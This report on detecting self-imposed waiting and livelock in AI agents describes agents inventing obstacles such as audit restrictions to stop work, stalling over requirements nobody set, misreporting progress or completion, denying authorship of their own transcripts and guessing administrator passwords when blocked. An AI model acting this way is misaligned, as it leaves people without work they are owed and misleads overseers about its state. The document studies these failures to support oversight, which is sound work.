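# Detecting self-imposed waiting and livelock in autonomous AI agents

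## What waiting, deadlock and livelock mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, and they spend part of that time waiting for a test run to finish, a file to appear or a person to approve something. Most of these waits are appropriate. But an agent can also wait for something nobody told it to wait for, because of its own earlier choice or belief (a self-imposed wait), or stay busy without getting closer to finishing the task (livelock). Neither fault necessarily produces an error message. Appropriate waits, self-imposed waits and livelock can all look much the same to an overseer, the person or program that watches the agent and may interrupt it.

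Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, faced this problem decades earlier. A machine that gets no answer from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow. The terms deadlock, livelock, starvation, safety and liveness come from work on distributed systems and from the theory of concurrent programs, and most apply to agents with small adjustments.

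### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent, describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. The model only writes text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. According to Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the harness assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the tool calls in the reply and checks which of them need a person's permission. It also records the conversation and handles dropped connections and other failures. A step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow from it. A turn covers everything between a message that starts work and the moment the harness hands control back. Joshi's own harness allows about 100 steps in a turn.

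A turn usually ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that this message may be an answer or a follow-up question, and that the loop ends either way. The end of a turn can therefore mean that the agent has finished or that it can't continue until somebody replies, and only the content of the message shows which.

The model computes nothing between steps. A human employee waiting for a colleague will eventually wonder what is taking so long, but an agent can reconsider its wait only when something starts another step. Even then, the model cannot tell that an hour has passed unless the harness includes the time, or news of some event, in the request.

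### A release agent with three open waits

Suppose a software company has an agent that publishes new versions of its library. At ten in the morning, the new version is ready except for three things. A remote test run, which takes about 40 minutes, is under way. The release manager has not yet given the approval that company policy requires before publication. The agent's notes also contain the line "documentation sign-off: pending", which the agent wrote the day before while drafting a checklist.

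No policy mentions a documentation sign-off, and nobody at the company has heard of one. The agent has no record of why it wrote the line, because the harness replaced the older conversation with a summary to save space (called compaction). Without the reason, the line looks like any other requirement.

The test run is a genuine dependency because the next action is impossible or forbidden without its result, and something other than the agent can produce that result. The approval is also a genuine dependency, even though the publish command would succeed without it. The sign-off is self-imposed, and an overseer could discover this by checking whether anything other than the agent's own note requires it.

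### Four ways to wait

The release agent could wait for its tests inside a single tool call. It runs a test command that takes 40 minutes, and the harness sends the model nothing until the command returns. Joshi notes that a blocked model can do nothing else and describes two remedies. The harness can kill the command at a fixed timeout and lose the work, or move it to the background and notify the model when it finishes.

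Another way is to sleep and look again. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, built 100 tasks in which an agent has to watch a simulated website until something happens, and gave some agents a tool that pauses for a chosen number of seconds. Those agents often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. Each pause ends in a fresh request to the model, so the agent pays for every look. (Patience is often right, of course: no amount of reloading a page makes concert tickets go on sale sooner.)

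An agent can also end its turn and sleep until a message wakes it. In the system described in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent can sleep until any message arrives, until all the child agents it started have finished, or until a separate computation ends, such as one that watches for a change to a file. The agent makes no model calls while it sleeps. But it sleeps forever if the message never comes, and in the documentation sign-off case nobody knows there is a message to send.

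In the last way of waiting, the agent looks busy, but its actions change nothing that matters. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model's reply is empty, the code adds a line asking for a real output and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of tries. Similarly, the release agent might repeatedly reformat the documentation, reread it and rewrite its status summary to prepare for a sign-off that does not exist.

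A log of actions does not always distinguish livelock from legitimate polling, because polling also repeats actions that change nothing. Polling is legitimate if something other than the agent can still change what is being checked, as with a test run that is still in progress but not a sign-off the agent has only imagined.

At half past ten, the overseer sees a running process, no error, and a last message that lists three pending items in the same words and format. The overseer can't tell from this which waits are necessary. Joshi similarly notes that nobody at the screen can tell a long silent stretch of reasoning from a model server that has stopped answering. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one. It proposes a standard that lets agents declare a task's state, with values such as "awaiting-approval"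 and "input-required", and the monitoring server never marks an agent as stalled because of a task in one of these waiting states. That is sensible for the manager's approval, but if the release agent also files its own sign-off under "awaiting-approval", that needless wait will never raise an alarm.

### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

A deadlock is a state in which each party in a group is waiting for another member of the group, so none can move. For example, two firms are deadlocked if each refuses to sign a contract until the other has signed. *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress* (Ho, Smith and Hand, 2005) gives an example in which neither side refuses to act. A sender transmits a batch of data, but the network loses all of it, so the sender waits for an acknowledgement while the receiver waits for the data. Both programs work as written, and the bug is the missing timeout.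 Agents and people can deadlock in the same way. For example, a release agent ends its turn by requesting approval in a channel the manager doesn't read, while the manager waits for the agent to report that it is ready.

In a livelock, the parties keep acting but make no progress. For example, two people meeting in a corridor both step aside in the same direction, then both step back, and keep repeating this. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, deadlocked threads (strands of a running program) sleep while they wait for one another, whereas livelocked threads execute but make no progress. Usage is not settled, though. Ho and colleagues found "livelock" used in the literature for starvation, for endless execution and for any failure to keep going. One of their examples involves only one program, a browser that loads page A, which redirects to page B, which redirects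 back to A. This broad sense is the useful one for agents because a single agent can livelock on its own.

Starvation happens when a party could proceed but never gets its turn, like a driver on a side road who must give way to endless traffic. The release agent would starve if the manager always handled urgent requests first and more of them kept arriving. Starvation is easy to miss in aggregate figures because the manager is busy and approving requests steadily, even though one request remains unanswered.

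The documentation sign-off fits none of these definitions neatly. The closest match is perhaps a deadlock with one member, since only the agent can end its own wait. The poor fit probably doesn't matter under the broader term that Ho and colleagues use, "standstill", which covers both deadlock and livelock and means that a system makes no forward progress. They call progress an "inherently domain-specific concept", so somebody has to state what counts as progress on a release before any program can detect the lack of it.

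### Safety, liveness and the need for a deadline

The distinction between safety and liveness properties, drawn informally in the 1970s, explains why self-imposed waiting and livelock are hard to notice. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines liveness formally. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Here, α is a finite record of what has happened so far, β is a possible continuation, and αβ is the two joined together.

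- P is a safety property if every execution that lacks P has some finite opening part α such that αβ lacks P for every β. The damage occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can mend it.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ has P. No finite record is beyond hope.

No finite record can refute a liveness claim, because by definition every such record has at least one continuation that makes the claim true. For example, three days of silence don't refute the claim that the release manager eventually approves, because an approval on the fourth day would make it true of the whole sequence. The same holds after three years of silence, and it holds for the sign-off too, since somebody might one day give it.

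There are two ways around this, both limited. First, Lamport observes in *Session 9 Liveness* that someone who knows which algorithm produced a record may be able to infer that the desired state will never be reached. That helps with the harness, which is ordinary code, but much less with a model, whose next action is hard to rule out in advance. Even the unbounded retry loop in the NVIDIA assistant stops as soon as the model returns a usable reply. Second, the record may contain a closed circle of waits. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, so a finite record can show a deadlock, provided it includes who is waiting for whom and no member of the circle can proceed any other way.

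In all other cases, a detector has to replace the liveness claim with a stronger one that can fail in finite time. The simplest way is to add a deadline. Lamport's example is a program that "eventually terminates". The claim that it terminates within a billion years is a safety property, because an observer could check it after a billion years. Ho and colleagues use the example of a response to every request within 10 seconds, and they advise against defining livelock by the pure liveness property. But people care about the original claim, and a deadline can fail when that claim holds. If the overseer sets the deadline at noon and the manager approves at 12:05, the detector will have raised an alarm over a wait that had nothing wrong with it. A missed deadline is a reason to suspect a problem, but it doesn't prove that the approval will never come.

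A progress measure, a quantity read from the state of the work that changes when the task advances, can make the suspicion better founded. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness rest on a well-foundedness argument, which uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. The number of tests still to run is such a quantity. If it drops every minute or so, the overseer can react after five minutes without a change instead of waiting the full 40, though this is still a time limit. For the approval, the overseer has only the deadline, because a manager who has nearly decided looks the same as one who has not opened the message.

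Whether a monitor can detect livelock depends on how it measures progress. In the protocol of Gosmar and colleagues, the agent raises a progress counter whenever it completes a model call, a tool call or a message. If the agent's main loop freezes, the counter stops rising, which reveals the failure. But an agent that keeps rewriting the same summary raises the counter with every pass, so the counter doesn't show that it is stuck.

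### What each mistake costs

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The rule about approval has both parts: the agent must not publish before the manager approves (safety), and the approval must eventually come (liveness). An overseer who lets a needless wait continue fails on liveness, while ending a proper wait early risks a safety violation that no later event can undo.

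A needless wait delays the work, even when it costs almost nothing. An agent that ends its turn on a Friday afternoon to wait for a sign-off nobody required may hold up a release until Monday. If the agent keeps checking while it waits, it also spends money. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched their tasks to as long as 40 minutes, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that repeatedly paused and checked the page cost a median of $4.65 per task, against $0.48 for agents with a tool that called the model only when the page changed. Those waits were necessary, so the extra money went on checking too often. The same checking during a self-imposed wait would cost as much and achieve nothing. Endless loops are worse because they don't stop on their own. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 code repositories for them and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. Almost all could exhaust a budget for model calls,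 and such loops can also repeat external actions, such as writing to a database or opening support tickets. A step limit would cap the loss, though an agent can still use up all the allowed steps without making progress.

An agent can also fail by cutting a wait short. In the 40-minute runs, most failures among the agents that slept and checked again came from giving up before the event had happened. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a customer-service test in which the model had to restore a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The model declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5, and the program running it stopped there. A timeout can also mislead the agent about whether a command has stopped. Joshi found that his harness, in one mode, reported a command as timed out after three seconds, although the command kept running and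 finished. If that command had published the library, an agent that believed the report and tried again could have published it twice.

No single time limit suits all three of the release agent's waits. With a thirty-minute limit, the agent would abandon the test run ten minutes before its result and treat a manager's long meeting as a fault. If it then took the expired limit as permission to proceed, it would publish an untested version without the approval that policy requires. A full-day limit would leave ample time for the tests and the approval, but the agent would hold up a finished release until the next morning while it waited for the documentation sign-off.

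## Testing whether a wait is genuine

A sensible limit for a wait depends on what kind of wait it is. The release agent's test run and approval are both genuine dependencies because the next action is impossible or forbidden until some event happens, and something other than the agent can cause that event.

This is a working definition, as there seems to be no standard one, though researchers who simulate groups of agents have come close. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, counts an agent as dependent for a goal if it has plans for reaching the goal but cannot carry out any of them alone. In one example, a telecommunications expert has two papers to review. The expert depends on a colleague to analyse the paper on signal processing. Nobody in the laboratory can analyse the paper on software engineering, so that goal is not achievable and there is no point in waiting. However, the definition leaves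 out forbidden actions. The release agent can run the publish command without help, so it counts as "autonomous" for publishing, even though company policy requires the manager's approval.

Falcone and Sapienza (2023), in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, separate objective dependence, which holds whether or not the agent knows about it, from subjective dependence, which is what the agent believes. The documentation sign-off is a subjective dependence with no objective one behind it. In their simulation, only an observer outside the simulated world can know the objective dependencies. The overseer of a real agent has no such view and must work from evidence, by asking five questions in order:

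1. What observable event would end the wait?
2. Who or what can cause that event, and did the request reach them?
3. Does the requirement trace back to an instruction, a rule or a tool's reply, or only to the agent's own earlier text?
4. Would the next action fail if the agent tried it now, and can a dry run show this?
5. Does the wait block all the work or only one branch of it?

Tracing the requirement shows whether the action is forbidden, and a dry run shows whether it is impossible, so neither can replace the other. Both checks should rely on logs, policy files and tools where possible, because an agent's own account of its wait may repeat the mistake that caused the wait.

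### The event and who can cause it

An event is observable if a person or a program could check whether it has happened. For example, "the test server reports a final result" is observable, but "the documentation is ready" is not until somebody names a file to inspect or a person to ask.

Programmers have left both genuine waits and ones that aren't genuine in their code for decades. *Wait For It* (2019) introduced the term "on-hold" technical debt for comments in which a developer admits to a stopgap and states what has to happen elsewhere before it can be removed. In *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined 1,530 comments in ten open-source projects, all of which mentioned a bug-tracker entry. Only 133 of the comments were waits, and the rest mentioned the bug for reference. Of the 40 waits still in the code, 10 were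 for bugs that had already been fixed. Developers removed about 53% of such comments on the day the bug was resolved, but 13% stayed for more than a year.

Because each comment named a bug, a program could look up whether the wait was over. Maipradit and colleagues' program counted a wait as over only if the tracker listed the bug as closed with the outcome "fixed", since developers also close bugs as "wontfix", and those fixes will never come. Identifying which comments described waits was harder. Their classifier found 70% of them, and about a fifth of the comments it flagged were not waits. If an agent records each wait in fixed fields when the wait begins, its overseer does not have to infer waits from prose.

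A genuine wait also needs a respondent who knows about it. The agent's log can prove that it sent a message, but not that anybody received it. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which agents divide up a task. In this system, an acknowledgement shows that the recipient has seen a request, but only a reply linked to that request ends the wait. The system also checks beforehand that the recipient can answer without first needing the waiting agent's work, which prevents some circular waits.

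The agent must also have asked for the specific thing it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five critical pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a person. The tool supplies a missing piece only if the agent asks about it directly. Similarly, an agent that needs a manager's approval for a release but asks only "Any thoughts on the release?" has not requested approval and may wait a long time for it.

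Sometimes an agent waits for a respondent that doesn't exist. Joshi lists a case in which an agent was told in the harness's standing instructions that a reviewer would merge its changes, but no such reviewer was running. The requirement came from an official source, but waiting could never satisfy it. An agent in this position should report a dead end to the overseer instead of recording a wait.

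### Where the requirement came from

The overseer or the harness traces a requirement by searching the log for its first appearance and checking who wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking what agents do and why, describes similar tracing for tool calls, including whether the inputs to a call came from an authorised source. For a wait, the overseer or the harness traces the condition the agent is waiting for.

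Agents do invent conditions. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that had to scrap some circuit boards damaged by condensation. The agent asserted that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, although they were in the warehouse with all the others. It searched the stock system for a "fridge" location, found nothing, and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. The search result was accurate, but it was not evidence that the boards had to be in a fridge. A tool's reply is a source for a requirement only if it contains that requirement.

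Agents sometimes invent official-sounding reasons for stopping. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports that agents under instructions they could not all satisfy made up obstacles such as audit restrictions and policy limits, and presented them as fact. Other invented reasons are flimsy, such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow", which Anthropic's *Long running tasks* gives as an example of an agent's excuse for stopping partway through a task. Searching for the source of the claim would expose either kind, but the search matters more when the reason sounds official, because an overseer could easily believe in an audit restriction.

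The wording of a note is a poor guide to its origin. When *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user, the agents often restated it as their own idea, and their use of phrases like "I think" more than doubled. A person's real instruction can therefore look like the agent's invention in the notes. Asking the model which text it wrote is also unreliable. In one of the tests in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding transcripts. The harness should record the author of each message as it arrives. Joshi's design, for example, marks every message that a person types as coming from a person.

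The search has to cover the original log, since a summary may have lost the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether agents still follow side instructions after compaction. One test requires the agent to show the user a drafted email and wait for approval before sending it. If the summary dropped that rule and the overseer searched only the summary, the wait would look self-imposed, and ending it would lead the agent to send the email without the user's consent. Joshi proposes reloading rules from their source after every summary and having the harness keep a full, append-only log.

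Finding the requirement in somebody else's text still doesn't show that a wait is genuine, because the author may have no authority over the task. *PIPES* (2026), which deals with untrusted content in tools' replies, attaches authority to the most specific source of a text rather than to the web page, inbox or tool that delivered it. If the release agent had read in another project's release guide that the documentation lead must sign off, that requirement would bind only the other project.

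The requirement must also still be in force. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examines the opposite fault, agents doing more than anyone asked. It checks whether each action falls under a mandate that was live when the agent acted. A mandate ends when somebody completes or withdraws it. Similarly, a holiday ban on releases lapses when the holiday ends. The audit also distinguishes questions from orders. A developer who asks "Why is this slow?" is asking for a diagnosis, not a rewrite. By the same reasoning, a manager who asks whether the documentation is up to date has not required a sign-off.

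If the search finds only the agent's own text, the wait may still be genuine, because the environment itself could prevent the next action. An agent that notes "cannot continue until the data file exists" may be correct even if no rule says so. A dry run can check whether the environment blocks the action.

### Testing the next action with a dry run

A dry run puts an action through its checks without letting it take effect. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes one in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The server fills in missing values, validates the request, passes it through the usual checkers and returns the result, but stores nothing. Add-on checkers could have side effects, so the server refuses the dry run unless all of them are declared to have none during it.

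This precaution matters because checking a request can itself change something. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* gives the example of quotas, where the checker adjusts the remaining allowance while it examines the request. If the checker treated a trial as a real request, the trial would use up some of the quota. Kubernetes also had an older kind of dry run that ran on the user's own machine and never contacted the server, so it could not detect problems that only the server checks for, such as certain invalid names. An agent therefore needs to know which checks a dry run includes before it draws a conclusion from a pass.

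A failed dry run supports the wait only if the awaited event would fix the failure. If publication fails because a password has expired, that failure is no reason to wait for the tests. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends determining what information is missing partly from the operation's list of required fields and documented constraints, rather than from the model's reading of the request alone. If an agent can't confirm something, it recommends one limited check, after which the agent either continues or hands the problem over. Without such a limit, the agent could livelock by repeatedly testing whether it needs to wait.

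An agent must never use a trial to find out whether it needs a person's approval. The release agent's publish command works whether or not the policy requires the manager's approval, so its success doesn't show what the policy requires. If approval is required, running the trial without it violates the policy. A dry run that publishes nothing avoids that harm, but its success still doesn't show whether the agent may publish when the rule is in a policy document that the publish command never reads.

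The agent should look the rule up instead. On GitHub, a service that stores code and can run jobs that publish it, a project can require a reviewer's approval before such a job starts. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job has the status "Waiting" until then, and it fails if nobody approves it within 30 days. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* adds that the job cannot read the passwords and keys stored for that environment until a reviewer approves. GitHub (2021) introduced an interface that gives programs access to these rules. The same interface can approve a deployment, so an agent that uses it to look up a rule should have read-only permission. An empty list of rules on GitHub does not prove that no policy exists, because many companies keep their policies elsewhere.

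Agents also need a legitimate way to hand over a task they can't finish. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), providing one reduced the share of blocked runs that included unsafe requests, such as guesses at administrator passwords, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

### How much of the work the wait blocks

An agent can be right to wait for a task's result but mistakenly hold up work that doesn't need it. Under the rule that Li and colleagues use, a task may start only when the team has accepted the results of all the tasks it depends on. An unfinished task therefore holds up only the tasks that need its result, directly or through other tasks, and unrelated work continues.

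Brown (2003), in *Modeling tough scheduling problems with project management software*, cites project management's standard guide, which distinguishes dependencies that must hold from those that ideally should. Many scheduling programs enforce both strictly, and Brown warns that enough optional links can turn a project full of parallel work into a mostly serial one. In one example, a planner links a worker's two independent two-day tasks so that the worker is not double-booked. If the second task then grows to four days, the program reports that the project's finishing date depends on this chain, although the work does not require that order.

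An agent that ends its turn to ask a question about one branch of its work also stops every other branch. If it has other work to do, it should record the wait and carry on with that work.

### Sorting the answers

The answers sort a wait into one or more of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What the answers show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The next action cannot work yet, and something other than the agent can change that | Another program is still writing the file that the agent needs |
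| Required approval | A rule or instruction in force forbids the action without a person's consent, even if it would succeed | The user must approve an email before the agent sends it |
| Stale | The event has already happened, or somebody has cancelled it | A code comment awaits a bug fix that arrived last year |
| Never requested | Somebody could cause the event, but no request reached them | The agent asked in a channel that the manager doesn't read |
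| Wrongly extended | The wait blocks one branch, but the agent has stopped all work | The agent ends its turn over one unanswered question |
| Self-imposed | The requirement has no outside source with authority, and nothing in the environment prevents the action | The agent stops because "it's getting late" |

Waiting for a required approval is also genuine, but it needs its own label because the agent can't test it with a trial or treat an expired deadline as consent. Some labels can apply together. For example, an approval can be both required and unrequested, in which case the agent has to send the request before waiting makes sense.

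The overseer should consider the label "self-imposed" last because it depends on having searched for a rule requiring the wait and found none. If the overseer couldn't search the policy files, or the harness discarded the original log, the wait's origin is unknown, and the overseer should ask someone who would know whether such a rule exists.

### Sensible choices and misread rules

A self-imposed wait can still be a good decision. Suppose the release agent has its test results and its approval by six o'clock on a Friday, and decides to publish on Monday, when engineers will be around to deal with any faults. The wait is self-imposed because the agent chose it when no rule required it and nothing prevented publication, but a manager might well agree with the decision.

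In *Best Practice 2*, part of its guidance on schedules, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks whether a schedule has any date constraint other than "as soon as possible", and whether its documentation justifies each one. An agent's chosen wait could be held to the same standard. It should have a stated reason and an end time, and the overseer should be able to see and cancel it, but the documentation sign-off meets none of these conditions.

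*AgentAbstain* (2026) lists eight situations in which an agent should hold back, and several involve no explicit rule about waiting. If a request lacks a necessary detail, the agent should ask for it, and this wait is genuine because only the user can supply the detail. If an action carries a serious risk, the agent should point out the risk and ask for confirmation. This wait is the agent's choice, but usually a good one. *AgentAbstain* also counts holding back too much as an error, for example when an agent refuses an instruction merely because it differs from what the agent expected.

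A misread rule is harder to catch than one with no source, because an overseer who looks for the source will find it. Suppose a company requires the security team's consent for major versions, and an agent preparing a minor version waits for that consent anyway. An overseer who checked the log would trace the wait to a real policy set by people with authority. Someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the policy's exact words with the case, so the agent should quote the rule in its record instead of paraphrasing it.

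The agent should treat the approval as required until someone responsible for the rule says otherwise, even if it rereads the rule and changes its mind. An unnecessary wait loses the company some hours, which is better than a release that the security team never approved. Agents are sometimes too lax about rules. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* also describes agents that ignored a policy on consecutive days off while scheduling an employee's vacation.

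### The wait record

A wait record keeps the answers where the agent, the harness and the overseer can all find them. AutoSwarm provides a published design. Its record has four parts:

- **The original request.** The system compares each incoming reply with the request, so an unrelated message from the same sender doesn't end the wait.
- **The expected respondent.** This is the agent that has to answer.
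- **The unresolved requirements.** These are the parts of the answer still missing, so that a partial reply does not count as a complete one.
- **The context for continuing.** This is what the waiting agent will need to know when it resumes, possibly long after its older conversation has gone.

Each wait can also have a time limit. When it expires, the system keeps the question open and passes it on, along with how long the agent has waited. The agent may then continue and state the gap as a limitation, or the question may go to its supervisor, another agent responsible for the larger goal. The supervisor can ask for clarification, reassign the work or remove an obsolete dependency. The system never treats a missing result as accepted because the limit has expired, and it should handle missing approvals the same way.

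These fields connect a wait to a task, but not to the instruction or rule behind it. *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (2016) describes a notation for diagrams of who relies on whom, with an optional field that explains why a dependency exists. An agent's wait record should have a similar field for the instruction or rule, but it should be compulsory and include a quotation from the source. It is also useful to record a way to check the awaited event, as in the study of code comments, and a list of the work that the wait blocks.

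How much the record helps is unknown, because Li and colleagues' experiments don't isolate its effect. They found that AutoSwarm completed more tasks than other systems. On 20 long programming tasks, its pass rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a single agent's, depending on the model. On 117 planning problems set in a simulation of the game *Minecraft*, it succeeded on 74.36%, compared with 60.68% for a single agent. Success on the planning problems fell to 70.09% without a statement of what each agent had to deliver, and to 61.54% without review by supervisors, but both of these versions kept the wait record. Li and colleagues also report no figures on how long agents waited or how many waits were needless. The case for keeping a record therefore rests on the design argument that the overseer can't check a reason nobody wrote down.

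### The release agent's three records

Suppose the release agent was instructed to publish the new version once its tests pass, and the test run started at ten o'clock. This wait is genuine because the test server can produce the final result that would end it, the server's job list shows that the run is under way, and the requirement to wait comes from the instruction. The agent can also safely try its next action, reading the result, and it finds that the run has not finished. Only publication has to wait, so the agent can draft the announcement and check the download links.

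The wait for approval would end when the release manager enters "approved" on the company's release form, which only the manager can do. When the harness checks the form, it finds no request. The agent had announced in the team's chat that the release was ready for approval, but the manager had not seen the message. So at ten o'clock the approval was required, but the agent had not properly requested it. The agent submits the form at 10:05, and the request appears in the manager's queue. The agent quotes the release policy as the source of the requirement. It runs no trial, because a trial can't test an approval. This wait, too, blocks only publication.

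The agent is waiting for a documentation sign-off, but it can't name a checkable event that would end the wait or a person who could cause one, and it has sent no request. The harness searches the full log and finds that the sign-off first appears in the agent's own checklist. No earlier message, policy file or tool reply mentions it. A dry run of the publication finds nothing missing that the sign-off would supply, though this result has no bearing on the manager's approval. The wait for the sign-off is therefore self-imposed.

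The completed records look like this (the deadlines are placeholders, since choosing their length is a separate problem):

| Field | Test run | Manager's approval | Documentation sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaited event | Final result on the test server | "Approved" on the release form | None that anyone can check |
| Expected respondent | Test server | Release manager | Nobody |
| Original request | Run started at 10:00, visible in the server's list | Form submitted at 10:05, visible in the manager's queue | None |
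| Source | Instruction: "publish once the tests pass" | Policy: "the release manager approves every publication" | The agent's own checklist |
| Unresolved | Pass or fail | Consent to this version | Nothing |
| Blocked work | Publication | Publication | None |
| Context for continuing | Version number, location of the results | Version number, publish command | None |
| Deadline | 11:00 | 12:00 | None |
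| On expiry | Check whether the run is still active and tell the overseer | Remind the manager and tell the overseer, but do not publish | Not applicable |
| Outcome | Genuine | Required approval | Self-imposed, closed at 10:10 |

The agent removes the sign-off from its list of pending items and tells the overseer why, so that anyone who does know of such a rule can object before publication. The harness keeps the record of the closed item, because otherwise the agent might find its old checklist after the next summary and start waiting for the sign-off again.

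## What agents report about their own waiting and progress

Much of a wait record comes from the agent itself, and asking the agent is the overseer's easiest check. The agent's answers can be wrong in several ways, and each kind of error needs a different response.

A false blocker is something an agent wrongly thinks prevents its next action, such as the documentation sign-off. An agent can also stop without believing it is blocked, for example by ending its turn with "Next I'll draft the announcement" when it could have done so at once. It can also misjudge its own progress, such as by reporting that it is about to upload the new version when it has already uploaded it. An overseer who believes that report will wait for work that is already done.

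### Progress reports checked against the task

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can report how far a task has progressed. They used τ²-bench, a collection of tasks in which an agent helps a simulated customer, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or nothing left to do. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checking the resulting state. Until something had changed, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the state is the same in both cases.

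Eleven models attempted the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them usually left the tag out. Among the seven that reported reliably were four successive OpenAI models, whose shares of correct reports were as follows:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
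| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The two older models were nearly always wrong partway through a task. They usually named a stage the task had already left, and less often claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes partway through, but described more than half of its finished tasks as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse after completion than partway through.

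GPT-6 Astra's errors look a little like a self-imposed wait. Excluding tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, the model was checked at 42 points where the task was complete but the customer had not yet written anything like "it works now", and it reported completion at none of them. Waiting for the customer to confirm may be reasonable if only the customer can see the phone, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that caution caused the pattern. Still, an overseer who relied on these reports would have kept finished tasks open.

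Asking the same agent again is a weak check. In about two-thirds of the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 runs with at least two mid-run reports, all of those reports were wrong. A wrong report also doesn't show that the work is going badly. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though the agent wrote in both of its mid-run reports that it had not yet acted.

The format of a report can also mislead a monitor. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a format for structured data, and the program that read the tags rejected every reply. The model scored zero at every stage until Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper, as they also did for GPT-5.6 Sol's figures in the table. An overseer's program with the same strict rule would have treated the agent as silent even though most of its reports were correct.

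### Missing reports and steps that belong to someone else

Ordinary conversations reach some stages more often than others, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios with a fixed point for each report. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should report that work remains. It might instead leave out the report, garble it, name the wrong stage, or go straight to notifying the participants.

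Six of the seven models reported correctly more often at the end of the task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was correct in 97.9% of cases when the task was finished but in 2.9% when one step was done and another remained. This was mostly because the models left the report out or made the next tool call instead, and little of it came from reporting the wrong stage. An agent that skips its report to notify the participants is doing useful work, so an overseer shouldn't treat a missing report as a sign of a stall.

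Wang and colleagues found that better instructions helped only slightly. Giving the six models the correct stage to copy closed at most about a sixth of the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation. A reminder placed just before the reply raised the share of correct answers by at most 9.3 percentage points.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles waiting. They removed the tool the model needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. Neither change advanced the task, but the share of replies that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

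A genuine wait often has both features. While the release agent's tests run, the remaining step belongs to the test server, and the agent has no tool to speed it up. The experiment suggests that an agent in this position may well report the task as complete, perhaps because its own part is over. By contrast, in the τ²-bench tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, the agent's job was complete once the transfer had gone through, but GPT-6 Astra reported completion at none of 18 such points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may take "completed" to mean that the customer's problem is solved. An overseer can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately, "Is there anything left for you to do?" and "Has the new version been published?"

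### How a wait can enter the log as a finished task

Many harnesses act on the model's signals without checking them. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, chosen to cover a range of designs. In 13, the model's output normally determines whether the run continues. In three, the framework's own code determines this, and the documentation for the remaining one doesn't make clear which does.

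Often the signal is a reply with no tool call. In OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, such a reply gives the run the status "FINISHED", which the code defines as having "completed the current task". OpenHands also has a "STUCK" status for agents that are in a loop or unable to proceed, but a separate detector assigns it. If the release agent ran on OpenHands and wrote "I will wait for the tests", the run would be logged as finished. An overseer scanning the statuses would have no reason to open it, and if nothing woke the agent when the tests ended, the release would stay unpublished.

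Wang and colleagues measured how the stopping rule affects agents' work, using eight models and the scripted scenarios. When a reply without a tool call ended the turn, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add. Task completion was 13.0 percentage points lower when agents had to include an explicit stage tag, although their instructions also differed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. A missing tag ended 22.7% of these runs, while a premature claim of completion ended only 1.6%. A harness that asks for progress reports should therefore let the run continue when one is missing.

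### Whether agents notice real blockers

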